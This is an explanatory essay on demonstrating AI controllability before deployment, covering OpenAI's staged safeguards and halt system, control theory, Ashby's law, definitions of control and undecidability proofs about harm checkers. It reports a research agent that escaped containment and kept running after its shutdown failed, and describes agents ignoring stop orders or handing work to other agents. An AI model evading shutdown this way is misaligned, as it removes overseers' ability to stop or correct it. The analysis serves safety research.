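# Showing That Advanced AI Can Be Controlled Before It Is Deployed, and Classifying AI Systems by Controllability

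## The question of showing control in advance

Named people control an AI system if they can set goals for it and reliably have it achieve them, which includes being able to stop or redirect it. Controllability is the property of a system that makes this possible. AI safety researchers disagree about how far people can control very capable systems, and about whether anyone can show before a system is deployed that it will be controllable. The dispute also matters for law because a government that could classify AI systems by controllability could allow some kinds and forbid others.

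In the late summer of 2026, the American company OpenAI was preparing to release a new AI model called Astra. *Path to Astra*, an OpenAI notice dated 1 September, placed the model at "Critical", the company's highest level of hacking ability. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's 2025 rules for severe risks, the company may not deploy a model with dangerous abilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and a model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development. A group of company leaders recommends the safeguards, and OpenAI's top management accepts or rejects the advice. Before the model has any record of public use, these people have to judge, among other things, whether anyone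 will be able to stop it or turn it to a different task once outsiders are giving it work.

Showing control in advance is partly a matter of ordinary engineering. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a central system that now connects to every job running a model on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt acts on the shared machinery that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher remembering to write a stop function, according to a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

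This supports only the claim that OpenAI's staff can stop a model on OpenAI's research computers. The 35-second figure doesn't show whether a customer could redirect the same model halfway through a long task. Controllability is relative to a controller, a set of goals and a setting, and a claim that leaves out any of them is hard to check. The 35 seconds also start only when somebody decides to intervene. In September 2026, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*, an automatic shutdown failed and a research agent kept running for about two and a half hours until a person stopped it.

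### Why people ask before release

Engineers usually find a machine's faults by watching it fail, and then repair them. Much of AI safety still works this way. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model left its test environment. OpenAI had time to pause and make repairs, but the argument for showing control before deployment is that some failures would not leave that time.

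In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a "push-button war". The machine could not learn from real wars, because enough of them to teach it properly would probably wipe out humanity first, so its designers would have to train it on a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country actually wanted, the machine might well win under those rules while the country was destroyed. The designers would discover the mismatch only in the war itself.

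Wiener also gave a simpler example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory at any point in those six months, but he lacked the information he needed to know that he should.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, applies the same concern to AI more capable than people. He wants an "undo" button for any decision to put such a system in charge, and observes that some proposed plans have none. He also thinks people will get several attempts at the easier control problems but only one at the hardest. This claim concerns an extreme case, and today's failures neither confirm nor refute it. But it explains why a good record of repairing present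 systems would not settle whether later ones can be controlled.

Another reason to ask early is the way developers make these systems, which Wiener explained with programs that play checkers. In the simplest kind, the programmer lists the things that matter in a position, such as the value of the pieces and their freedom to move, and gives each a numerical weight. The program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, so anyone who reads the program can see why it prefers one move to another. With a learning program, the programmer still knows the method for setting the weights but no longer chooses them. From time to time the program stops playing, reviews the record of past games, and resets the weights to the values that would have fitted the won games best. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who wrote them.

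A modern neural network takes this much further. Its developers choose the overall design, the training data and a rule for scoring outputs, and an automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights, often many billions of them, until the outputs score well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, and the network forms its own features instead of using a short list of named ones. The source code shows how the computer multiplies and adds the weights, but very little about what the system will do when someone tries to shut it down. Researchers can study the weights directly, but their methods so far give only partial readings. Yampolskiy contrasts this with a fixed program for tic-tac-toe, which a person can verify from its source code and which he calls fully controllable, explainable and safe.

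### Kinds of system, and the stages before release

The tic-tac-toe player is an example of narrow AI, a system built for one bounded kind of task. General AI is a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work people do, and a superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly all of it. These terms describe how capable a system is, while "agent" describes how it works. An agent chooses and carries out sequences of actions toward a goal. A chess program that suggests a move and waits is barely an agent. A system that does a programming job by opening files, running commands, reading the errors and deciding what to try next is clearly an agent. Stopping it halfway may leave the job in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

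Self-modification also makes it harder to show control in advance. A system modifies itself when it changes its own program or weights, or builds its successor. What a developer learned before the change is then evidence about a different system, and someone has to show that it still applies to the new one.

Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He follows fields like cryptography, where researchers study the worst case because a method that handles it will also handle easier ones. But showing that nobody can control a self-improving superintelligence would not show that nobody can control a narrow system, or a general one that cannot alter itself. He leaves those cases to future work, and they include the systems that developers have to make decisions about now.

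Deployment means putting a trained system to use, either internally, where the developer's own staff use it for their work, or through release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes different safeguards for the research, internal deployment and external deployment of a model. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review that covers both the model and its safeguards, 日本時事新聞 reported.

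During research, the model runs in isolated environments, and OpenAI trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. Internal deployment ends this isolation and gives the model access to the internet, the staff's Slack messages, and the company's source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI describes this step as a large change in risk. Release then suddenly increases the number and variety of users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm.

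So "in advance" refers to more than one date. Public discussion tends to focus on release, but that is late to first examine a claim of control, because by then an agent may have spent weeks working inside the systems its developer uses to build and run everything else.

### What no general checker can do

Mathematicians showed long before modern AI that no tool can correctly determine, for every AI system, whether it will stay within limits.

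The starting point is the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will eventually stop on a given input or run for ever. The question is undecidable, which means no single procedure answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program and every input. This result goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Running the program gives an answer only if it stops. A program that is still running after a year may stop the next day or never.

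Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, every property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable. Such properties include whether a program will ever produce a certain output and whether it will never do anything on a given list of forbidden things. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains an "if" statement, which a simple search can settle.

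A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. A checker can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by approving everything, but neither kind is useful. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that covers all programs, always gives an answer, and is both sound and complete about behaviour, so any real checker must give up at least one of these properties. Where safety is at stake, it is sensible to give up completeness, which means the checker will reject some safe systems.

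The theorem does not rule out a proof about one particular program, such as the tic-tac-toe player. A developer who is free to decide what to build can choose a program that is easier to check.

### Where the question came from

In 1960, before any system existed that could justify the worry, Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He was comparing machines with slaves, such as the clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman and in practice ran his master's affairs. This is only an analogy, and his argument about speed is stronger. A machine need not be more intelligent than people to escape their control, because it can finish a task before they understand how it is doing it. He allowed that people might eventually understand any machine, but he worried that they would do so too late.

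The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which gave the subject much of its present vocabulary, divides methods of control into two kinds. Capability control limits what a system can do, by running it in a restricted environment, fitting an off-switch, or setting tripwires that detect forbidden behaviour. Motivational control shapes the system's goals so that it would avoid harm even if the restrictions failed. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure for a superintelligence, and thinks developers will probably have to build in motivational control during design, because it would be too late after deployment.

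OpenAI's balance between isolation and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) shifts as a model moves from research to public release. During research, the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because, as 日本時事新聞 reported, it does not think that alignment can yet prevent harm by itself. As release approaches, the company reduces isolation and has to rely more on alignment, together with monitoring and filters that block dangerous requests. The developer therefore relies more on the model's motives when it is least able to confine the model. This seems hard to avoid, because people want AI systems for what they can do outside isolation.

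In 2020, Yampolskiy complained that researchers had assumed the control problem was solvable. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a class of unsolvable problems before they spend money on solving it. He looked for such a check on AI control and found no proof, only opinions, some of which included probability estimates. Tobias Baumann, for example, estimated about a 90 percent chance of solving only a narrow form of alignment, or about 80 percent after accounting for people who disagreed with him. Yampolskiy places the burden of proof on those who say that the control problem is solvable.

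Requiring developers to show in advance that AI can be controlled is a stricter demand than most engineers face. Nobody proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible before setting out to build an aeroplane. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes at length, made the related point that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every design anyone will ever think of, so one working example would refute it. The lack of a proof that control is possible does not prove it impossible. Yampolskiy also argues directly that control is impossible, but his complaint about the lack of proof is reasonable even without that argument, because a developer who tells the public that people will be able to control a system should give them some reason to believe it.

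Yampolskiy drew two practical conclusions. He wrote that future work should establish clear boundaries between controllable and non-controllable systems, and that people should consider limited moratoriums (temporary halts) and even partial bans on certain types of AI. His paper gives a tic-tac-toe player as an example of a controllable system and a self-improving superintelligence as an example of an uncontrollable one, but it does not specify where the boundary between them lies. The journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, still states that the possibility of controlling general AI "has not been formally established".

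By December 2026 the systems at that stage are doing serious work. Astra can break into well-defended computers with little guidance. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI has set 10,000 agents to work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluid flow. OpenAI's staff also use new models on the company's own code before the public sees them.

Developers have started to ask for something like the demonstration of control that Yampolskiy found missing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper from October 2026, calls on governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the month before, goes further and would require structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in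 which a model tries things and a scoring rule rewards what works. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to match the rigour of safety cases in the aviation and nuclear industries, because new complexity emerges at each new level of AI capability.

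## Stating what it means to control an AI system

A claim that people can control an AI system has to state how often they will succeed and what the speaker means by control, as well as naming a controller, a set of goals and a setting. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. Four definitions are worth comparing, because developers would collect quite different evidence depending on which one they adopted.

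### Steering a system to any state

The oldest of the four definitions comes from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots. Engineers describe a system by its state, a list of numbers that, together with later inputs, determines how the system will behave. They call the system controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs can move it from the first to the second in a finite time.

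Take a system whose state is two numbers, s and g. Left alone, s stays the same and g doubles at every step. An operator has one input, u. A matrix A = diag(1, 2) records how the state changes by itself, and a column B records how the input enters. If B = (1, 0), the input affects only s:

- new s = s + u
- new g = 2g

The operator can set s to any value. But if g starts at 1, it will go to 2, 4, 8 and so on, whatever the operator does.

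Engineers can detect this with a rank test. If the state starts at zero, the operator's first input, u₀, moves it to B·u₀. At the next step, A multiplies that state and the operator adds a second input, u₁, so the state becomes AB·u₀ + B·u₁. Every state the operator can reach is therefore a combination of B and AB, since further steps add no new directions when the state has only two numbers. Here AB = (1, 0), the same as B. The matrix [B, AB] has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so its columns supply only one independent direction and its rank is 1, but steering two numbers requires rank 2.

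Let the input enter both numbers, so B = (1, 1). Then AB = (1, 2), and the matrix [B, AB], with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), has rank 2, so the system is controllable. One input can steer both numbers because they respond to it differently over time. To get from zero to s = 3 and g = 5, the operator applies u = 2, which makes both numbers 2, and then u = 1, which makes s = 2 + 1 = 3 and g = 4 + 1 = 5. Gilbert (1963) gave a shortcut for systems in this diagonal form: a row of zeros in the input matrix shows that the system is not controllable. B = (1, 0) has such a row, for g. The shortcut works here because the two numbers on the diagonal differ. If s and g both stayed the same without input, an input that entered them equally could only move them together.

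Being able to steer a system is of little use if the operator can't tell what state it is in. Engineers call a system observable if they can work out its state from its outputs. If a gauge shows only s, the readings are the same whether g is 5 or 5 million. A gauge that shows s + g is enough if the operator waits one step. If it reads 8 and then, with no input, 13, the doubling of g must have added 5, so g was 5 and s was 3. The test for observability mirrors the rank test. The gauge's row C = (1, 1), stacked on CA = (1, 2), has rank 2, while a gauge that shows only s gives (1, 0) twice and rank 1. Wiener's bottle manufacturer had an observability problem, because he could have stopped his factory at any time but did not know that he should.

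Safety doesn't require the ability to reach every state. For example, nobody wants to be able to reach the state in which an AI agent has published a company's customer records. A system can also fail the rank test harmlessly. If g halves at each step instead of doubling, and the input still affects only s, the rank is still 1, but g shrinks toward zero without any input. Engineers call such a system stabilizable.

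In another respect the definition is too weak, because it covers reaching a state but not staying there. An operator who has steered the system to s = 3 and g = 5 can't hold it there, since holding s needs u = 0 and holding g needs u = −5. People mostly want to keep an AI agent within acceptable states for a whole job and to be able to stop it safely from whatever state it is in.

Under this definition, engineers show that a system can be controlled by calculating from known equations. They can do this for a heating system. Nobody has equations that describe an agent built on a neural network, and the files, websites and people it deals with, in terms that would separate safe states from unsafe ones. The definition also requires only that a suitable sequence of inputs exists, so a system could meet it even though a person might never find that sequence, or might find it too late.

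Engineers have nevertheless applied some of these ideas to AI. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the international standards body ISO, covers the observability of states and the transitions between them. It also covers the process and cost of transferring control, which the rank test leaves out. Someone who takes over a task from a machine needs time to understand what the machine was doing.

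### What the car does when told to stop

Yampolskiy begins by distinguishing four types of control according to what a self-driving car does when a passenger says, "Please stop the car!"

- **Explicit control:** the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway.
- **Implicit control:** the car stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder of the road.
- **Aligned control:** the car's model of the passenger suggests that she wants a toilet, so it pulls over at the first rest stop.
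- **Delegated control:** the car does not wait for an order. It stops at the gym, because it has calculated that she would benefit from a workout.

An evaluator could test explicit control by timing how quickly the car stops after the order. To test implicit control, she would also need an agreed definition of a safe stopping place. For aligned control, she would have to find out what the passenger wanted, and perhaps only the passenger could tell her. Under delegated control, there is no order to compare with the car's behaviour, and Yampolskiy writes that in this case the AI is in control. A developer could show that passengers were healthier and happier, but that would be evidence of their welfare, not of their control of the car.

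None of these types is best in every case. If the passenger has smelled smoke, the car should stop immediately, although driving on to the rest stop would be right on most days. So a developer might well want one system to combine two types, using common sense for ordinary requests but obeying an emergency stop without first interpreting it. Yampolskiy does not think literal obedience is a desirable aim, because orders can conflict and human language is ambiguous. He also argues that no type of control gives people both control and safety. Even someone who rejects that argument can use his distinction between types, because "the car obeys its passenger" could describe explicit, implicit or aligned control, and testing a system for one would not show that it has another.

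### Setting goals and getting them

Chin and colleagues define control in terms of human goals before applying it to machines. Control is the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that somebody desires, or a set of such states. By this definition, nobody controls faster-than-light travel, because it is impossible, or the sunrise, because it will happen whatever anyone does. Nor does anyone control the result of an honest lottery, because nobody can win one reliably. The reliability required depends on the context and on who sets the goal. An engineer, for example, might require a piece of computer equipment to work 95 percent of the time.

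The definition separates the entity that sets a goal, which may be a person, a company or a looser group, from the system it uses to achieve the goal. An entity needs four things to be in control. Chin and colleagues explain several of them using the example of an office that somebody wants to keep within 2°C of 20°C.

1. **Goal setting.** The entity must be able to set goals and also to change them when they fail or stop being useful. An office manager who could never alter the target temperature would have lost part of her control, even if the heating worked perfectly.
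2. **A working control loop.** The system must repeatedly sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene. In the office, this means a thermometer, a rule for switching the heating on, and a heater.
3. **Requisite variety.** The system needs enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it. A heater that copes with mild weather may fail in a blizzard, and a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year is useless however powerful the heater. Unused capacity doesn't count. If someone has configured the heater never to run at full power, its "effective variety" is lower than its "intrinsic variety".
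4. **Goal alignment.** The goals of the system's parts must serve the goals of the whole. A delivery company might pay its drivers a bonus for every parcel whose barcode they scan at the right address, and a dishonest driver could then scan the parcels and keep them. Goals need to agree only where they meet, so it doesn't matter to the company that the driver is also learning the guitar.

The fourth requirement is the hardest to meet with AI agents. Chin and colleagues treat a simple AI program as a system, but they are willing to treat a more autonomous agent as also being an entity with its own goals. A company can't simply choose such an agent's goals, just as it can't choose a driver's, so it has to use constraints and incentives.

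They also insist that control depends on who holds it and at what level. A delivery company controls whether its parcels arrive on time, while the driver controls how the truck gets there. When the *Titanic* hit an iceberg, the collision opened five watertight compartments. If it had opened only four, the crew would have lost control of those compartments, but the ship would have stayed afloat. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the crew would have lost the ship, but the passengers would probably still have reached New York. Someone can therefore control one goal without controlling another, even when one is a step towards the other. An AI company's staff may be able to halt a model reliably without being able to predict what it will write next.

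Absolute control is also impossible, according to Chin and colleagues, because no control loop is perfect and no system has a response to every possible disturbance. A developer who calls a system fully controllable, without qualification, is overstating what control can achieve.

Their definition covers more than control of a particular AI system. They do not think controlling what matters to people requires controlling the AI itself. People can also lose control of something important without any AI gaining it. Their examples include courts swamped with fake evidence that people have made with AI. Every program involved might have done exactly what its user asked. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to control its own system without addressing this wider problem.

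Under the formal definition, an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and has adequate systems for achieving them. Someone who had given up trying to stop an agent, and so no longer set that goal, could still count as being in control. Chin and colleagues count a partial loss of the ability to set goals as a loss of control, but a developer could still see what its system does well and then claim those things were the goals. To prevent this, the developer should write down the goals before the evaluation and include stopping and redirecting the system among them.

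### How many responses are enough

The idea of requisite variety comes from Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which gives a short proof. Ashby imagines a game between two players, D (disturbance) and R (regulator). D chooses a row in a table. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes at first that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different disturbances always gives different outcomes.

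Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 4 responses. Any given outcome appears at most once in each of the four columns, so R can produce it against at most 4 of the 12 disturbances. The 12 disturbances must therefore lead to at least 12/4 = 3 different outcomes, whatever R's strategy. If only one outcome is acceptable, at least 8 of the disturbances will lead to an unacceptable one. R would need at least 12 responses to force the same outcome every time.

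With r disturbances and c responses, there are at least r/c outcomes. On a logarithmic scale, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses, which Ashby summarizes by saying that only "variety can destroy variety".

This is a lower limit, and R may do worse. Ashby's printed table has 9 disturbances and 3 responses, which again gives a minimum of 3 outcomes, but with the entries he chose, R can do no better than 5.

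The law is a fact about the arrangement of tables, so no invention can overturn it, but whether it applies to a particular case depends on the table. The assumption that outcomes don't repeat in a column matters a great deal for AI, because a shutdown leads to much the same outcome whatever the agent was doing beforehand: the system stops. The shutdown column has the same entry in every row, so that one response can deal with all 12 disturbances. Ashby covers such cases with a more general version of the law. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to r/(kc). With 12 disturbances, 4 responses and k = 2, this is 1.5, so at least 2 outcomes remain. With k = 12, the law allows all the disturbances to lead to the same outcome.

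People therefore don't need a separate response to everything an agent might do, provided that the shutdown works and stopping the agent is acceptable. But stopping an agent halfway through moving a company's payroll records to a new database may leave some staff unpaid, so the right response in that case depends on how far the agent has got.

Ashby also compares two kinds of defence. A tortoise's shell turns many different blows into the same negligible disturbance. A fencer without armour has to watch his opponent and meet each attack with the right parry, which takes information and skill. An isolated test environment protects a developer roughly as the shell protects the tortoise, because it makes a wide range of actions harmless without anyone having to recognise them. Once the agent has internet access and real users, its overseers are more like the fencer. A developer who claims control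 then has to explain in much more detail what the overseers can see and how they can respond.

### Intervening while the system runs

*Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) defines an agent as controllable if higher-priority signals can reliably constrain, interrupt, override or redirect it during execution, and if it works normally when no such signal is active. The second condition excludes programs that never do anything, which would otherwise qualify.

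Li and colleagues list five properties that a controllable AI system should have. Authority means that a higher-priority order overrides the current task. Interruptibility means that the system stops in time, which takes more than a verbal refusal. An agent that acknowledges the order but continues with a different tool, or passes the job to another agent, has not stopped. Runtime enforceability means that something blocks a forbidden action during use, whereas training alone may only make the action less likely. Persistence means that a restriction still holds after many steps and messages. Auditability means that the system keeps a record so that people can check afterwards who ordered what and whether it happened.

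To demonstrate this kind of control, an evaluator interrupts an agent during realistic work and watches what it does. Li and colleagues have built a set of tasks for this. The method is more practical than control theory because the evaluator needs no equations for the agent. She also doesn't have to guess the user's unspoken wishes, as she would for Yampolskiy's aligned control. OpenAI's central halt is an attempt to make a model interruptible whether or not it cooperates.

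The definition is narrower than that of Chin and colleagues because it mainly concerns the power to intervene, and people also need to know when to use that power. Li and colleagues propose continuous monitoring as part of the surrounding architecture, but a system could have all five properties while its overseers had no idea that anything was wrong. They also recognise that somebody must decide who has the authority to interrupt an agent, which their definition does not specify. They present the architecture as a design target rather than a finished system.

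They accept that stronger control has drawbacks, including needless interruptions and blocked work, and think that more flexibility may be reasonable where little is at risk. They argue that when an agent can move money or run code, losing control of it may do more harm than occasionally stopping it for no good reason. This seems right, and it means the required reliability should depend on how the agent is used.

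### Control and alignment

It is easy to confuse control with alignment. One formal definition of alignment, from a writer named Worley whom Yampolskiy quotes, makes the difference clear. Let U_H(x) be the value that a human H places on an option x, and U_A(x) the value that an AI system A places on it. Then A is aligned with H over a set of options if, for every pair x and y in the set,

U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

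In words, whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the AI. The definition only compares two rankings, so a system could satisfy it and still ignore every instruction it was given.

So a system may do good without being controllable. The car that drives its passenger to the gym might be right about her health every time, but she still couldn't make it take her home. A controllable system can also do harm, because a machine that reliably obeys its controller will carry out bad orders too. Yampolskiy adds that a developer who lets any user control a system is not controlling it. If a thief with a stolen password can direct an agent as easily as its owner can, the owner does not control the agent, even though it obeys orders.

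According to Li and colleagues, alignment shapes what a system does by default, while controllability concerns whether people keep their authority when the default is unsafe, insufficient or in dispute. They draw this distinction in reply to the objection that failures of control are really failures of alignment, and that a better-aligned model would accept an order to stop. The objection may still be correct about a perfectly aligned model, but developers have to work from evidence, and evidence for one property is poor evidence for the other. A year of good behavior doesn't show whether a model would obey an order that conflicted with its task if it never received such an order. Similarly, a model that halted whenever asked might still do serious harm when nobody was watching.

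Alignment and control affect each other. Poor alignment makes control harder because an agent that works against its overseers creates new disturbances for them to deal with. But as Chin and colleagues point out, the rules that keep a part aligned with the whole often reduce what the part can do. For example, delivery drivers who are allowed no discretion are easier to direct, but they can't choose another route when a road is closed.

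### A claim that someone can check

A developer could combine the useful parts of these definitions in a statement of the following form:

> [Named people] can get [this version of the system] to [achieve these goals], and can stop or redirect it within [this time], in [this setting], despite [these disturbances], with [this reliability]. They will know when to intervene because they can see [these signs]. The claim lapses if [these things change].

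The table fills it in for an imaginary agent that repairs faults in a company's software. The numbers are only illustrations.

| What to state | Example: a software repair agent |
|---|---|
| Controller | The two engineers on duty, whose names are on a rota. Other staff and customers have no authority over the agent. |
| System | Version 3, with its present weights, instructions and tools |
| Goals | Repair the faults on a list. Change no files outside one code repository. Stop, or move to another fault, when an engineer says so. |
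| Kind of obedience | A common-sense reading of repair requests, and a literal reading of "stop" |
| Setting | Internal use on isolated computers without internet access, with at most 10 copies running and no task longer than eight hours |
| What the controllers can see | Every command and changed file as it happens, with an alarm for any attempt to write elsewhere |
| How they intervene | They halt the agent through the computers that run it, then restore the last working version of the code. |
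| Disturbances | Unclear fault reports, crashed tools, misleading instructions inside files, and attempts by the agent to continue after an order to stop |
| Reliability | It halts within 60 seconds of at least 999 orders in 1,000, and changes task correctly after at least 95 in 100. It never changes a file outside the repository. |
| Not claimed | That the engineers can predict each line of code, or that customers could control the agent |
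| When the claim lapses | The developer changes the weights or tools, connects the agent to the internet, or runs more copies. |

A critic can now challenge particular lines. Two engineers who easily handle one alarm might struggle with ten at once, so the developer should test them with all ten copies running. The 60 seconds, like OpenAI's 35 seconds, exclude the time people take to notice a problem, which the developer should state separately. Restoring the old code deals with the damage a sudden halt might do, but only if the agent can't alter the saved copy.

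The entries under reliability also require different kinds of evidence. The developer can estimate how often the agent halts when ordered to by ordering it to stop many times. But no number of trials can establish that the agent will never change a file outside the repository, so the developer needs a barrier that makes such a change impossible and a reason to believe that the barrier has no gaps.

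## What no general procedure can decide about programs

A developer's claim that a repair agent will never change a file outside one repository covers everything the agent's program could ever do. By Rice's theorem, no single procedure can settle such claims correctly for every program. Several writers have used this result to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI. Each of their proofs assumes something about what kind of program an AI system is.

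### From halting to harm

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned the halting problem into a problem about harm. They published a journal version in 2021.

Suppose somebody has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always finishes, and it correctly reports whether running the program on that input would harm people. Now take any program T with an input I, and build a new program, which Alfonseca and colleagues call HaltHarm:

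1. Run T on I, sealed off from the outside world.
2. When T stops, do something that harms people.

The first step can't hurt anyone, and the program reaches the second only if T stops. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when T stops on I. Giving HaltHarm's code to the harm checker, without running it, would reveal whether T stops. Since this would work for every T and I, a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

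The proof doesn't depend on what counts as harm. If the second step is changed to "print the letter Q", the same reasoning shows that no checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether it prints a Q. Programmers work comfortably with that limit, which is one reason to question how relevant the theorem is to AI.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that needs no unknown program T. His program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when he wrote, holds that there is no such number. The program will therefore eventually open the safe if and only if the conjecture is false. Mathematicians have checked every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding a counterexample, so the safe stayed closed, as expected, when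 Pérez-Acle ran the program for up to a million steps.

Anyone who can program could read this code in a minute, but its safety depends on a conjecture about numbers that is hard to prove, so the difficulty has nothing to do with the obscurity of neural networks. Proving the conjecture would also prove the program safe.

### One program or every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to the journal article in February 2021. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* points out that the theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, while developers want to check particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers have even proved that an operating system does what its designers specified.

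CSER is right about the theorem, but Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate a universal machine, which means it can run any program it receives as input. The possible inputs to even one such system include every program, so no procedure can determine for every input whether the system will do harm. CSER answers that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people choose which procedures to follow based on reasons.

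Alfonseca and colleagues defend their assumption partly by noting that programmers would write a superintelligence in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation. This proves little, because programmers also write tic-tac-toe players in such languages. Their better argument is that people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change, which are too open-ended for the restricted programs that engineers can now verify. This argument has become stronger since 2021, because AI agents now routinely write and run programs and would be much less useful if they couldn't.

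Alfonseca and colleagues also assume that the system's language contains an explicit operation that harms people, but this part of the assumption is easier to avoid. For example, a system could run any program it is given and perform every computation, yet have no instruction for writing to a disk outside one folder. None of the programs it runs could then write anywhere else. An engineer can establish this by examining the system that runs the programs, without examining the programs themselves. Web browsers use roughly this method to run untrusted code.

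So the ability to run any program makes a system's safety undecidable only if those programs can also reach the forbidden action. If that action is writing a file, a developer can try to remove every route to it. A developer cannot list every route to "harming people", because even an agent that can only send messages may harm someone with a message. That problem is serious, but it comes from the difficulty of specifying harm. Alfonseca and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that someone has already written perfect rules in a precise language.

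The proof also assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. Melo, Máximo and colleagues use this gap in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), proposing AI designs that always halt. But a finite question can still be hard. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the "busy beaver" problem of finding how much a very simple machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. The best five-state machine anyone had found ran for 47,176,870 steps. In 2021, researchers believed about 40 other five-state machines would run for ever but could not prove it. An online collaboration settled them all in 2024, with arguments suited to the individual machines. No general method covers machines of every size, but people could still answer the question for those with five states.

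Alfonseca and colleagues expect that anyone judging whether a machine is harmful will have to accept some error rate, which may be very small but can't be zero. They also note that people run billions of programs without any proof of safety, but doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence.

### Why "never" is hard to certify

Pérez-Acle, of Universidad San Sebastián in Chile, asks which half of the problem is impossible. He imagines a gatekeeper who reads programs that an AI assistant has written and decides which may run, using one rulebook for what to permit and another for what to forbid. Every decision must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. A class of programs is confirmable if a search for certificates eventually succeeds for every program in the class and never succeeds for a program outside it, though in the second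 case the search may go on forever.

He considers three rules separately:

| Rule | Can the gatekeeper confirm every violation? | Can the gatekeeper confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes, by running the program until it happens | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

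HaltHarm explains the first row. If every safe program had a certificate, anyone could solve the halting problem by running T while searching for a certificate that HaltHarm is safe. Either T would eventually halt, or the search would find a certificate, which would show that T never halts.

Secrets are harder still. Take a program that publishes 0 immediately if its secret is 0, but if its secret is 1, runs T first and publishes 0 only when T stops. If T never stops, the second run stays silent, and the difference gives the secret away. The gatekeeper can't confirm the leak by watching, because the silent run might publish its 0 in the next minute. (Pérez-Acle's rule ignores timing, so being slow does not count as a leak.)

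His example for requests is a program that receives a number n and runs T for n steps. If T has stopped by then, the program goes into an endless loop. Otherwise, it answers. The program answers every request only if T never stops, so answering a thousand requests promptly does not show that it will answer the next one.

Pérez-Acle then proves more generally that evidence can confirm that a program belongs to a class of behaviour only if a finite record of its visible actions settles the matter, regardless of what the program does later. He advises people who write rules for AI agents to use requirements of this form where they can, such as "publish a signed statement before acting". The weakness of this advice is that an agent can comply by publishing the statement and then do damage. People who want to control a system will often need it never to take a certain action, and they will have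 to ensure this by restricting what programs may run or by blocking the action as it happens.

### Programs written to defeat their checker

The gatekeeper could respond by adding more rules. Pérez-Acle shows that this always leaves something out, and he constructs the missing program.

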